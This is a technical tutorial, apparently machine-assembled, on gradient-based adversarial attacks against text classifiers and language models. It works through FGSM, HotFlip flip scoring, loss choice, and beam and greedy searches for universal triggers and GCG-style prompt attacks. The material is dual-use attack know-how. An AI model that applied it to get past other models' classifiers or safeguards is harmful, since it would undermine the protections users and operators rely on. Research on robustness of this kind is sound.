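# Gradient-based replacement of characters, words and phrases in attacks on neural text models

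## The fast gradient sign method and how neural models read text

Gradient-based token replacement is a way to attack neural networks that process text. The attacker computes how fast the network's error would change with each number in its input, then uses those rates to choose a character, word or phrase to replace, insert or remove so that the network gives a wrong output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack on image classifiers that researchers adapted to text between 2016 and 2019. They worked with convolutional and recurrent networks, whereas nearly all of today's large language models use a later architecture, the transformer.

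An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although it stays close to an ordinary input and a person would label it as before. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks back to 1988, with demonstrations on linear spam filters in 2004 and on deep image networks in 2013. Spam is a good example of why text is harder to attack than images. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, point out that a spammer has to get an advertisement past the filter while keeping it legible enough to sell the product.

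### Loss, gradients and access to the model

A classifier takes a list of numbers x and returns a probability for each possible class. The loss L is high when the correct class receives a low probability. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

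Training adjusts a model's parameters (its learned numbers) to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input. To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient g, a list in which each entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as the input number xᵢ rises. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so finding g takes little compute even for an input of many thousands of numbers.

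Computing g exactly requires access to the model's parameters, and an attack that uses this access is called white-box. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and must either estimate the gradient from repeated queries or develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training data. It acknowledges that this is a strong assumption about the attacker, but argues that systems should be tested against the worst case. Attacks are also classed as targeted, if they must produce one chosen wrong output, or untargeted, if any wrong output will do.

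### Deriving the best small change

The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of its input, and finding the single worst change to an input is hard. FGSM replaces the loss by a straight-line approximation around the current input. If the attacker adds a change δ to x, the linear estimate of the new loss is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This sum could grow indefinitely without a limit on δ, so the attacker changes each input number, such as a pixel value in an image, by at most ε in either direction.

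The limit applies to each number separately, and each term of the sum contains only one δᵢ. The problem therefore splits into n problems, each of which is easy: make gᵢδᵢ as large as possible with δᵢ between −ε and ε. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|, and where gᵢ is zero the choice makes no difference. Put together:

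δ = ε · sign(g), with an estimated gain in loss of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

For an input of three numbers with g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.05) and ε = 0.1, the signs of g are plus, minus, plus, so δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The three terms contribute 0.03, 0.01 and 0.005, for an estimated gain of 0.045. Raising all three numbers by 0.1 would give an estimated gain of only 0.025, because the second term would be −0.01.

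The third number moves as far as the first, although its gradient is six times smaller, because each number has its own limit and moving one less would not let another move further. If the attacker instead limits the overall (Euclidean) length of δ, the best change is proportional to g itself. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) works through the general case. The form of the attack therefore depends on the kind of limit, and a cap of ε on every number turns out to be the wrong kind for text.

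For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired class and steps in the opposite direction, by −ε · sign(g), to make that class more probable. In both targeted and untargeted attacks, larger values of ε make a misclassification more likely but also make the change easier for a person to notice (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*).

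For logistic regression, a simple classifier, FGSM's straight-line approximation of the loss finds the most damaging change exactly. The loss is curved, but it depends on the input only through a weighted sum, so the change that moves the sum furthest in the wrong direction also raises the loss most. For deep networks, the method is only approximate, and experiments must determine whether the approximation is useful.

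### Results on images, and why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on image models of their time, including maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
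| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression (3s against 7s) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% on the unaltered digits. People could still read the altered digits easily at ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, since MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink. In the paper's best-known example, a much smaller step of ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record, changed GoogLeNet's label for a large ImageNet photograph from panda to gibbon. In the same paper, training on FGSM images made a maxout network more resistant to the attack.

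Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average absolute value m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn. This increase grows with n, even though each input still moves by only ε. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

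Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the effect grows with √n rather than n, as in the original argument, because designers usually start a network's weights at smaller values when a unit has more inputs, with a typical size around 1/√n. They proved this for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, though stronger regularisation (penalties that keep the gradients small) weakened it. The effect is still large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a unit had that many inputs, each with a weight of size 1/√n, a step of ε = 0.007 would change its sum by about 2.7, while noise of the same size with random signs would typically change it by about 0.007.

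Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that there is no consensus on whether this causes adversarial examples. They observe that attacks using many small gradient steps do better than FGSM's one large step, which suggests that the curvature of the loss matters too. They hypothesize that adversarial examples arise because the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class spread over almost every dimension of the input space (about 3,060 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10), so any image lies close to some image of any other class.

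The vulnerability remains. In the same comparison, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was 94.78% accurate on clean images but 0% accurate against a set of strong attacks with ε = 8/255. One of the most robust networks reached 71.07%. An attacker doesn't need to know the cause, though. FGSM needs a gradient that points in a damaging direction, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in their experiments that the linear part of the change in loss outweighed the rest. That can be true even if curvature accounts for the extra damage from repeated steps.

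### From text to numbers

Pixels are already numbers, but text has to be converted into numbers. The first step is to split it into tokens, the units a model processes. A token may be a character, a word or a piece of a word (a subword). The word "unreadable" is ten tokens in a character model and one token in a word model whose vocabulary includes it. A subword model might split it into "un", "read" and "able". Most current language models use subwords because a fixed list of them can be combined to form words that aren't on the list.

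A one-hot vector represents a token by its position in the model's vocabulary. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the position of the token present and 0 everywhere else. With an alphabet of only a, b, c and d, the letter c would be (0, 0, 1, 0). *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) describes a character model that uses an alphabet of 70 characters and takes in texts of up to 1,014 characters, so its input is a grid of 70,980 numbers, almost all of them zeros. The model represents a blank as a column of 70 zeros, which matters below.

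One-hot vectors for words would be tens of thousands of entries long and would not encode which words are similar. Word models therefore represent each token by an embedding, a much shorter list of learned numbers. The embeddings form a table with one row per token, and multiplying a one-hot vector by the table selects that token's row. The word model that Liang and colleagues attacked used 300 numbers per word, from a table other researchers had already trained. Subword models work the same way.

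All of this arithmetic is differentiable, so backpropagation gives an input gradient for text just as it does for images, either for each entry of the one-hot vectors or for each number in the embeddings. An attacker can compute ε · sign(g) and add it to the input vectors, but has trouble turning the result back into text.

Suppose the letter c is encoded as (0, 0, 1, 0), the gradient there has the signs (+, −, −, +), and ε is 0.1. The new vector is (0.1, −0.1, 0.9, 0.1). The network can process this vector, and the loss may well go up, but a one-hot vector contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so the new vector is not a letter and cannot be typed. Rounding to the nearest letter gives c back for every ε below one half, since the entry that began at 1 remains the largest. To reach the letter a, the attacker has to take the third entry from 1 to 0 and the first from 0 to 1. Every other letter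 is equally far from c, so no small change to the vector produces a different letter.

The method works little better on embeddings. In a table with only two numbers per word, "good" might be (0.2, 0.7), "bad" (−0.5, 0.1) and "film" (0.4, −0.3). A step of ε = 0.1 could then move "good" to (0.1, 0.8), which is not a row of the table. Some rows in a real table are closer together than others, which helps an attacker somewhat, but the points between rows still correspond to no word.

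According to NIST, a main difficulty in attacking text is that images vary continuously and text does not, and an altered text must also respect meaning. Image files are discrete too, with 256 levels per colour value, but those levels are ordered and close together, so rounding an attacked pixel to the nearest one weakens the attack very little. The tokens in a vocabulary have no such fine steps between them.

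### FGSM applied directly to a text

Liang and colleagues tried FGSM on the character model of Zhang and colleagues, which was trained on encyclopedia descriptions in 14 classes. The model correctly placed a short description of the Suzuki DR-Z400, a dual-purpose motorcycle, under Means of Transportation. When they applied FGSM to the whole input and turned the result back into characters, the predicted class changed to Company. However, the attack also garbled the text, which now read "TheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle" and so on, after a string of stray letters.

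In that text, every original letter is unchanged and only the spaces have been replaced. The encoding probably explains this, although Liang and colleagues do not discuss it. A letter starts with one entry at 1, which remains the largest after a small step. A blank starts with all zeros, so after the step every character with a positive gradient is tied at ε, and one of them replaces the blank. A program that breaks ties by taking the first candidate would favour the start of the alphabet. The printed text is consistent with this, since ten of the 18 letters that replaced spaces are a and none comes after g.

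Liang and colleagues also tried a more sparing attack on the same description, altering only the characters with the largest gradients. Seven characters changed, and the middle of the sentence became "afdual purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea". A patient reader can work out the original, but nobody would take this for ordinary writing. The researchers went on to use the gradient to locate influential phrases, which they altered by other means.

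## From a gradient step to the replacement of one token

FGSM changes every input number slightly, so applying it to a text usually produces vectors that don't correspond to any text. An attacker could take the step anyway and then replace each shifted vector with the nearest real token. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the linear estimate of the loss but evaluates it only for changes that turn one token into another. Every such change produces something a person could type, and the attacker uses the gradient to rank the candidates.

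### The score of a flip

Suppose that token a stands at some position in the text, so that its one-hot vector has a 1 at entry a. To replace a with b, the attacker subtracts 1 from entry a, adds 1 to entry b, and leaves every other number in the input alone. All but two terms of the linear estimate are then zero:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_b − g_a

Here g_b is the input gradient at that position for token b, even though b isn't in the text. Backpropagation returns a derivative for every entry of the one-hot vector, including those that are 0, so a single gradient covers all possible replacements. The best flip has the largest g_b − g_a over all positions and tokens.

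For example, take the text "ca" in an alphabet of four letters, with these made-up gradients:

| Position | Letter now | g for a | g for b | g for c | g for d | Best flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | c | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | c to d: 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 2 | a | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | a to c: 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |

The attacker would change the second letter and get "cc". The largest gradient in the table is the 0.4 for d at position 1, but the flip at position 2 scores higher because removing the a there contributes 0.5. Within one position, g_a is the same for every candidate, so the best replacement is the token with the largest gradient. The subtraction affects the choice only when the attacker compares positions. Because of it, a token with a negative gradient can be worth inserting. For example, replacing c with b at position 1 has an estimated effect of −0.1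 + 0.2 = 0.1.

Estimating the best flip from the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, as Ebrahimi and colleagues point out. To find the best flip exactly, the attacker would have to run the model once for every possible flip. The character model of Zhang and colleagues has 1,014 positions and 70 characters, so a text that fills the input would require 1,014 × 69 = 69,966 runs.

This shortcut reduces accuracy. A linear estimate describes the loss only near the current input, and a flip changes two input numbers by 1, whereas the panda example changed each number by 0.007. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which studies how much each token contributes to a language model's output, proves that where the output curves, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the change. An attacker on images can reduce this error by choosing a smaller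 ε, but an attacker on text cannot make a flip smaller.

### Why the sign function drops out

FGSM needs only the signs of the gradients because each input number has its own limit. Flips come with a different restriction. The size and direction of the change are fixed at −1 for the old token and +1 for the new one, so the attacker's only decision is which flip to pick from a finite list. That requires comparing the sizes of the gradients, and the sign function throws the sizes away. At position 1 in the table, a and d both have positive gradients and would tie, although the scores of the two flips are 0.5 and 0.6. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, thousands could tie. (One early attack on words does bring the sign back, by looking for a word whose embedding differs from the present one in the directions of the gradient's signs.)

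Under the linear estimate, a mixture of tokens, say half a and half d, can't score higher than the best single flip, because its score is the weighted average of the scores of the flips it combines.

### The same score from embeddings

Attackers of word and subword models usually work with the gradient for the embedding instead of the one-hot vector. This gives the same score. Write e_b for the embedding of token b and h for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at the position in question. The model gets its embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table, so raising entry b of the one-hot vector by a small amount adds that amount times e_b to the embedding. The loss then changes at the rate

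g_b = e_b · h

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The same holds for a, and therefore

g_b − g_a = (e_b − e_a) · h

The left side is the one-hot form used by Ebrahimi and colleagues. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses the form on the right side to search for universal triggers, which are token sequences that cause a chosen output when added to almost any input. The two sides are exactly equal because multiplying by the embedding table involves no approximation, so any error in the estimate arises in the layers after the embedding.

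The earlier toy table had the embeddings (0.2, 0.7) for "good", (−0.5, 0.1) for "bad" and (0.4, −0.3) for "film". Let h be (−2, −1) at the position of "good". The one-hot gradients are then −1.1 for "good", 0.9 for "bad" and −0.5 for "film", so the flip to "bad" scores 0.9 + 1.1 = 2.0 and the flip to "film" scores −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6. The embedding form gives the same score for "bad", since (−0.7, −0.6) · (−2, −1) = 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0.

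The embedding form is convenient because h has only as many numbers as an embedding, a few hundred in the models of the time, and multiplying it once by the embedding table scores the entire vocabulary. Wallace and colleagues did this by brute force and found that it took less computation than a single forward pass for every model they considered. The embedding form also helps to show that the estimate should be most reliable for tokens with nearby embeddings, because swapping them changes the vector passed to the network only slightly, even though all swaps are the same size in one-hot terms.

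Researchers still use this score on current language models, and not only to attack them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a language model's written reasoning, which a competitor might copy to train its own model. The defender replaces the tokens for which the score estimates the largest increase in the copying model's loss on test questions. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same difference of embeddings to estimate how much each token of an answer contributed to the answer's reward. It substitutes the reward for the loss and a neutral placeholder for one of the two tokens. This again saves computation, because it takes one backward pass instead of a forward pass for every token.

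The formula applies only to the model's input tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* that a transformer with a subword vocabulary has no gradient for single characters. In their example, changing "boston" to "bosfon" replaces one token with three ("bo", "sf" and "on"). A typo of this kind is therefore not a flip in such a model, though it is in a character model.

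### Aiming at a chosen output

As in FGSM, a targeted attack tries to lower the loss for the desired output, so the best flip is the one with the most negative g_b − g_a. Wallace and colleagues minimise this loss. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, maximise the negative of the loss, which is equivalent.

Their translation attacks also show how much an attacker can vary the goal without changing the formula. They maximise the loss for one word alone to remove it from a translation, and minimise the loss for a new word to put it in the old one's place.

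### From "film" to "flim"

Liang and colleagues' character model classified a description of the film *Maisie* as Film with 99.6% confidence. When they changed one occurrence of "film" to "flim", a misspelling from a collection of common spelling errors, the model classified the text as Company with 99.0% confidence. They included the gradients to show that the change moved the text away from Film and toward Company.

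The misspelling consists of two flips: i becomes l in the second position of the word, and l becomes i in the third. Each flip contributes two terms. For a removed letter the attacker subtracts the gradient, and for an added letter the attacker adds it:

| Change | Effect on the loss for Film | Effect on the loss for Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second letter: remove i | +0.01913 | −4.61543 |
| Second letter: add l | +0.00707 | −1.71717 |
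| Third letter: remove l | +0.03177 | −7.62243 |
| Third letter: add i | +0.01457 | −3.50519 |
| Estimated total | +0.073 | −17.46 |

All eight terms have the sign that the attacker wants. We must calculate the losses from the reported confidences to compare the totals with what happened. Liang and colleagues don't name their loss function, but the gradients fit cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a class's probability. In every row, the number for Company is about −241 times the number for Film. Cross-entropy produces a constant ratio like this when two classes share nearly all the probability, and a ratio of 241 corresponds to a probability of 99.6% for the leading class.

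| | Before | Estimated after the change | Actual value after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss for Film | 0.004 | 0.077 | at least 4.6 |
| Loss for Company | 5.5 | −12.0 | 0.01 |

The actual loss for Film is at least 4.6 because the model gave Film at most the remaining 1% of the probability. The loss therefore rose by at least 4.6, about sixty times the estimated increase of 0.073. The estimated loss of 0.077 would mean that the model still gave Film about 93%, and an attacker who relied on that estimate would have dismissed the misspelling as useless.

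The estimate for Company is wrong in the other direction. The loss was 5.5 and can't go below zero, so the estimated fall of 17.46 is about three times the largest possible fall.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

The reason lies in the last step of the model. A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. For a class y with probability p_y, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

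(p_y − 1) × (gradient of z_y) + the sum, over all other classes i, of p_i × (gradient of z_i)

When the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.6%, the first factor is −0.004 and the other probabilities add up to only 0.004. Even if a change in the input changes the logits a lot, only about 1/250 of that effect carries over to the loss. For Company, which starts at 0.4%, the first factor is −0.996, so almost all of the effect carries over.

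The loss for the correct class is nearly flat while the model is confident and becomes steep once confidence drops, so a linear approximation at the starting point underestimates how much a replacement raises this loss. The loss for an improbable class starts out steep and flattens as that class becomes probable, so the approximation overestimates how much a replacement lowers it.

Subtracting the loss for Film from the loss for Company removes this effect, because the difference equals the logit of Film minus the logit of Company. This margin was about 5.5 before the misspelling. The two estimates together predict a fall of 17.5, and the real fall was at least 10.1, to −4.6 or below. The predicted fall was therefore at most 1.7 times the real one, and it correctly implied that Company would overtake Film. Most of the sixtyfold error in the loss for Film came from converting logits into a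 loss. Curvature in the rest of the network, including any interaction between the two flips, would account for the remaining error.

### Which loss to use

A small gradient doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice of flip. With two classes, the scores computed from the correct class's loss are the scores from the other class's loss times a negative constant (here −1/241), so both losses rank the flips in the same order. The small gradient therefore does no harm if the attacker only needs to rank flips within a single text, as long as the computer can still represent the numbers.

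With more classes, the two losses can rank flips differently. The loss for the correct class gives more weight to flips towards the wrong classes that already have the highest probability. If Album had a probability of 0.3% and Company 0.1%, an attack on the loss for Film would mostly follow the gradient towards Album, so an attacker who needs the model to predict Company should use the loss for Company.

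The choice of loss also matters when the attacker averages gradients over many texts, as Wallace and colleagues do for their triggers. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 99.6% on one text and 60% on another. Under the loss for the correct class, the factors are 0.004 and 0.4, so the second text counts a hundred times as much as the first, even though the model is harder to fool on the first. Under the loss for the target class, the factors are 0.996 and 0.6, so the first text counts for more.

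Rounding causes a further problem at very high confidence. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to 1, which for two classes happens at a margin of about 17. The first factor in the gradient is then exactly zero. Croce and Hein showed the effect on an image classifier whose gradient was zero for almost every input number, so a standard attack had little effect. Dividing all the classifier's logits by a constant doesn't change any classification, but it made the attack far more successful.

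*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a similar pattern for FGSM on CIFAR-10 images. The average size of the gradient was 2.07 where the attack succeeded and 0.034 where it failed, and the average margin was 7.2 where it succeeded and 18.7 where it failed. A large margin itself makes an image harder to attack, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the gradient caused the failures. But in at least one of the failures, a step along a different model's gradient did cause an error, so there was a damaging direction that the model's own gradient didn't reveal.

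*Logit Margin Matters* (2023), also on images, reports that the gradient of the loss for a target class fades too, once the target leads by a wide margin. By then the attack on that model has succeeded, so the fading matters mainly to attackers who want a large lead in the hope that the altered input will work on other models.

Attackers can avoid both problems by using the margin as the loss, since its gradient contains no factor that shrinks with confidence. Croce and Hein tested a standard multi-step attack on 43 image models trained to resist attacks, and the models' average accuracy under attack was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin. The difference between losses can be much larger for unusual models. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence in which the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Attacks with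 cross-entropy left it 24% accurate, or 18% after the researchers scaled the logits down. When they replaced cross-entropy with the distance that the model used to choose a class, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Liu and colleagues applied the margin loss to text in their attack on BERT and three other transformers. They use the gradient of this loss to choose which words to alter. In sentence classification, they keep lowering the loss until the logit of a wrong class exceeds that of the right class by 7, which makes the wrong class about 1,100 times as probable under the model.

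## Making several replacements and checking the estimate

One flip often isn't enough to change a model's answer, and the gradient used to choose the first flip is a poor guide to the second. Replacing a whole token is a large change to the input, and because the network's later layers combine neighbouring tokens, it also changes the gradients at other positions. An attacker who wants several flips therefore needs a search procedure, and may also want to run the model on the altered text to check the gradient-based estimate.

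### Greedy search and beam search

The quickest method is to compute the gradient once and make the r highest-scoring flips together. Ebrahimi and colleagues do this when they produce altered texts for training a model, because they need many of them. When they attack a trained model, they recompute the gradient after every flip.

In greedy search, the attacker makes the flip with the highest score, computes the gradient for the new text, and repeats until the model errs or the budget runs out. An early mistake stays in the text. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping b altered texts at each step. The attacker computes a gradient for each text, scores every possible next flip, and keeps the b resulting texts with the highest total scores. Greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

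Ebrahimi and colleagues obtain these totals by adding up estimated gains. If x₀ is the original text, and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two flips, then three flips c₁, c₂ and c₃ together score

(gain of c₁ estimated at x₀) + (gain of c₂ estimated at x₁) + (gain of c₃ estimated at x₂)

In the earlier example with the text "ca", changing the second letter to c scored 0.7 and changing the first to d scored 0.6. Making both flips at once would give "dc", with an estimated gain of 1.3. Suppose that the attacker instead uses a beam of two, keeps "cc" and "da", and computes a new gradient for each. With made-up numbers for the second step, the best continuations might be:

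| Texts in order | First gain | Second gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ca, cc, dc | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| ca, da, dc | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| ca, da, db | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Greedy search would follow the first row, while beam search finds "db" in the third. The table also gives two different totals for "dc". At least one must be wrong, because the real difference in loss between "ca" and "dc" doesn't depend on which letter the attacker changed first. An attacker could avoid part of this error without extra forward passes. Computing a gradient already requires a forward pass, which yields the actual loss of the current text, so the attacker could replace every term except the last with a measured change in loss.

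In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments on a character-level model, beam search with a width of ten was more effective than greedy search, especially when they required the model to be highly confident in its wrong answer.

### What the gradient saves

A beam search that keeps b texts at each step and makes r flips takes about b·r forward passes and as many backward passes. Running the model on every possible flip instead would take about b·r·L·|V| forward passes, where L is the number of tokens in each text and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

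For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70, making five flips with a beam of 10 takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes with the gradient method, and 700,000 forward passes with the exact method. Both figures are slightly too high because the first step starts from a single text, and the exact figure also counts 70 new characters at each position instead of 69. The gap is wider for subword models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single exact step on a 20-token prompt would take a million forward passes.

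### Running the model on a shortlist

When the gradient estimate is unreliable, the attacker usually uses it only to pick a shortlist of k candidate replacements, then runs the model on each one and keeps the candidate with the best actual loss. This works as long as the shortlist includes a good replacement, even if the estimate doesn't rank the best one first.

Wallace and colleagues use beam search to find their triggers. They work through the trigger's positions from left to right, take the k best-scoring tokens for each, and rank the resulting sequences by their measured loss on a batch of texts. With a beam of size b, each position requires up to b·k evaluations of the batch.

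Later methods differ in how they choose candidate replacements. Among those that *TROPT* (2026) compares, AutoPrompt (2020) and ARCA (2023) use the gradient to sample candidates, then measure the loss of each. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG, 2023), now a common baseline, draws 512 candidates in total from the 256 highest-ranked tokens at each position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, it tests about one in 2,000 possible replacements.

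A rougher gradient may be enough if the attack still chooses among candidates by their true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) keeps GCG's loss and final selection unchanged but replaces the gradient computed by backpropagation with a predicted one.

### How many candidates and how wide a beam

Wallace and colleagues tested both settings in an appendix. They varied k in an attack on a sentiment classifier, with a five-word trigger and a beam size of one, and found that more candidates greatly improved the results. If the linear estimate had ranked tokens perfectly, k = 1 would have been enough, so the test is also evidence that the top-ranked token is often not the best one.

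Wider beams made little or no difference to the triggers' success rate in classification, but they helped substantially in reading comprehension, where the model answers questions about a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their reading comprehension triggers were ten words long, including the fixed answer that the attack was meant to make the model give, while most of their classification triggers had one to three words. Replacements have more opportunity to interact in a longer trigger, and greedy search handles interactions badly.

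| Task | Candidates per position (k) | Beam width (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, word model | 20 | 1 |
| Sentiment, attacked through characters | 20 | 3 |
| Inference between sentences | 40 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension | 20 | 5 |
| Text generation with GPT-2 | 100 | 1 |

They used these settings in the main experiments. They chose small values because they had few graphics processors, and suspected that larger values would work better. Starting from different random triggers hardly mattered, since each search ended at a similar loss. They also tried an attack closer to FGSM, in which they took a small step along the gradient in embedding space and then moved to the nearest token. This attack converged more slowly than the one using the linear estimate.

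The finding that beams add little in classification also holds for BERT, a transformer. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) compared searches that use no gradients and rank replacements by the model's output, allowing only replacements close in meaning to the original words.

| Search | Movie reviews: success | Movie reviews: model runs per text | Sentence pairs: success | Sentence pairs: model runs per text |
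| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35.0 | 19.9% | 7.2 |
| Beam of 4 | 21.4% | 95.1 | 20.1% | 12.3 |
| Beam of 8 | 21.8% | 174.9 | 20.1% | 17.8 |

On the movie reviews, beam search with a width of eight took five times as many runs as greedy search and raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points. Even a search that sampled replacements at random and kept any that helped succeeded on 17.3% of the reviews, with 15 runs per text. These results make sense because the similarity rule left very few options to search, an average of 0.72 permitted replacements per word.

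When Berger and colleagues dropped the restrictions on meaning, all three searches in the table succeeded every time. Random sampling then succeeded on 98.7% of the reviews with only 16 runs per text, but it changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for greedy search. A careful search therefore still helped to keep the number of changes down.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) study an attacker who may replace up to m words, each with an alternative from its own list, to raise the model's output for a target class. They prove that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Their proof shows that an efficient method for every case would also solve the subset-sum problem, which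 asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

If the linear estimate were exact, gains at different positions would add up, so the attacker could find the best replacement for each word separately and make the m most valuable ones. Lei and colleagues propose submodularity, a form of diminishing returns, as a weaker assumption that still allows conclusions about greedy search.

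Let S be a set of positions in the text, and let f(S) be the highest output the attacker can reach by changing only the words at those positions. The function f is submodular if adding a position to a set raises f by at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first. In that case greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. The argument for this classic bound is short:

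1. Call the difference between the best possible value and the current value the gap. Adding all m positions of the best solution would close it.
2. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding those positions one at a time to the current set sum to at least the gap. At least one of them therefore closes 1/m of it.
3. Greedy search adds the position with the largest gain, so it closes at least as much. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

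With five replacements, the remaining gap is at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, so greedy search achieves at least 67% of the possible increase.

Lei and colleagues claim submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a word-level convolutional network without dropout or a softmax. Its filters read non-overlapping windows of words, its output weights are never negative, and every permitted replacement raises the input to each filter. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that never decreases and is concave, meaning it flattens as its input grows.

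The claim about convolutional networks needs stricter conditions than these. For example, a filter might read two words and output the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or zero if the input is smaller. If its input starts at 0 and replacing either word adds 1, one replacement leaves the output unchanged, but both together raise it by 0.5. The second replacement therefore adds more than the first, so returns increase. The claim holds if each window covers one word and each word has only one alternative.

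The result for recurrent networks is also narrow, because it assumes a concave activation function and a single hidden unit. The common activation ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, isn't concave, and tanh is concave only for positive inputs. The recurrent networks that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units.

A softmax also breaks the assumption, because the probability of an unlikely class rises slowly at first. If a class's logit is 6 below that of its only rival and each flip narrows the gap by 2, its probability goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, 11.9% and 50%, so each flip adds more than the one before. With two classes, the attacker can avoid this by measuring progress as the difference between the logits. But the guarantee also assumes that the attacker can compute f(S) exactly, which includes reconsidering earlier replacements whenever a new position is added to the set.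 And 63% of the possible increase may not be enough to change the model's answer.

The experiments in the same paper are more useful to a practical attacker. Lei and colleagues compared three ways of replacing up to 20% of the words in texts for a convolutional classifier:

| Method | News | Email | Yelp reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose replacements by the linear estimate alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
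| Run the model on each replacement, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Use the gradient to pick five words, then run the model on combinations of replacements | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The percentages are success rates. The combined method took about a quarter of the time of the method in the second row. Its advantage in accuracy may be partly due to the set-up, since the classifier ran with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. Lei and colleagues note that this noise could hide the gain from replacing a single word. The set-up is a less likely explanation for the linear estimate's poor result. They attribute that result to synonyms, which can have quite distant embeddings, while the gradient describes only the area close to the current word.

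### How accurate the linear estimate is

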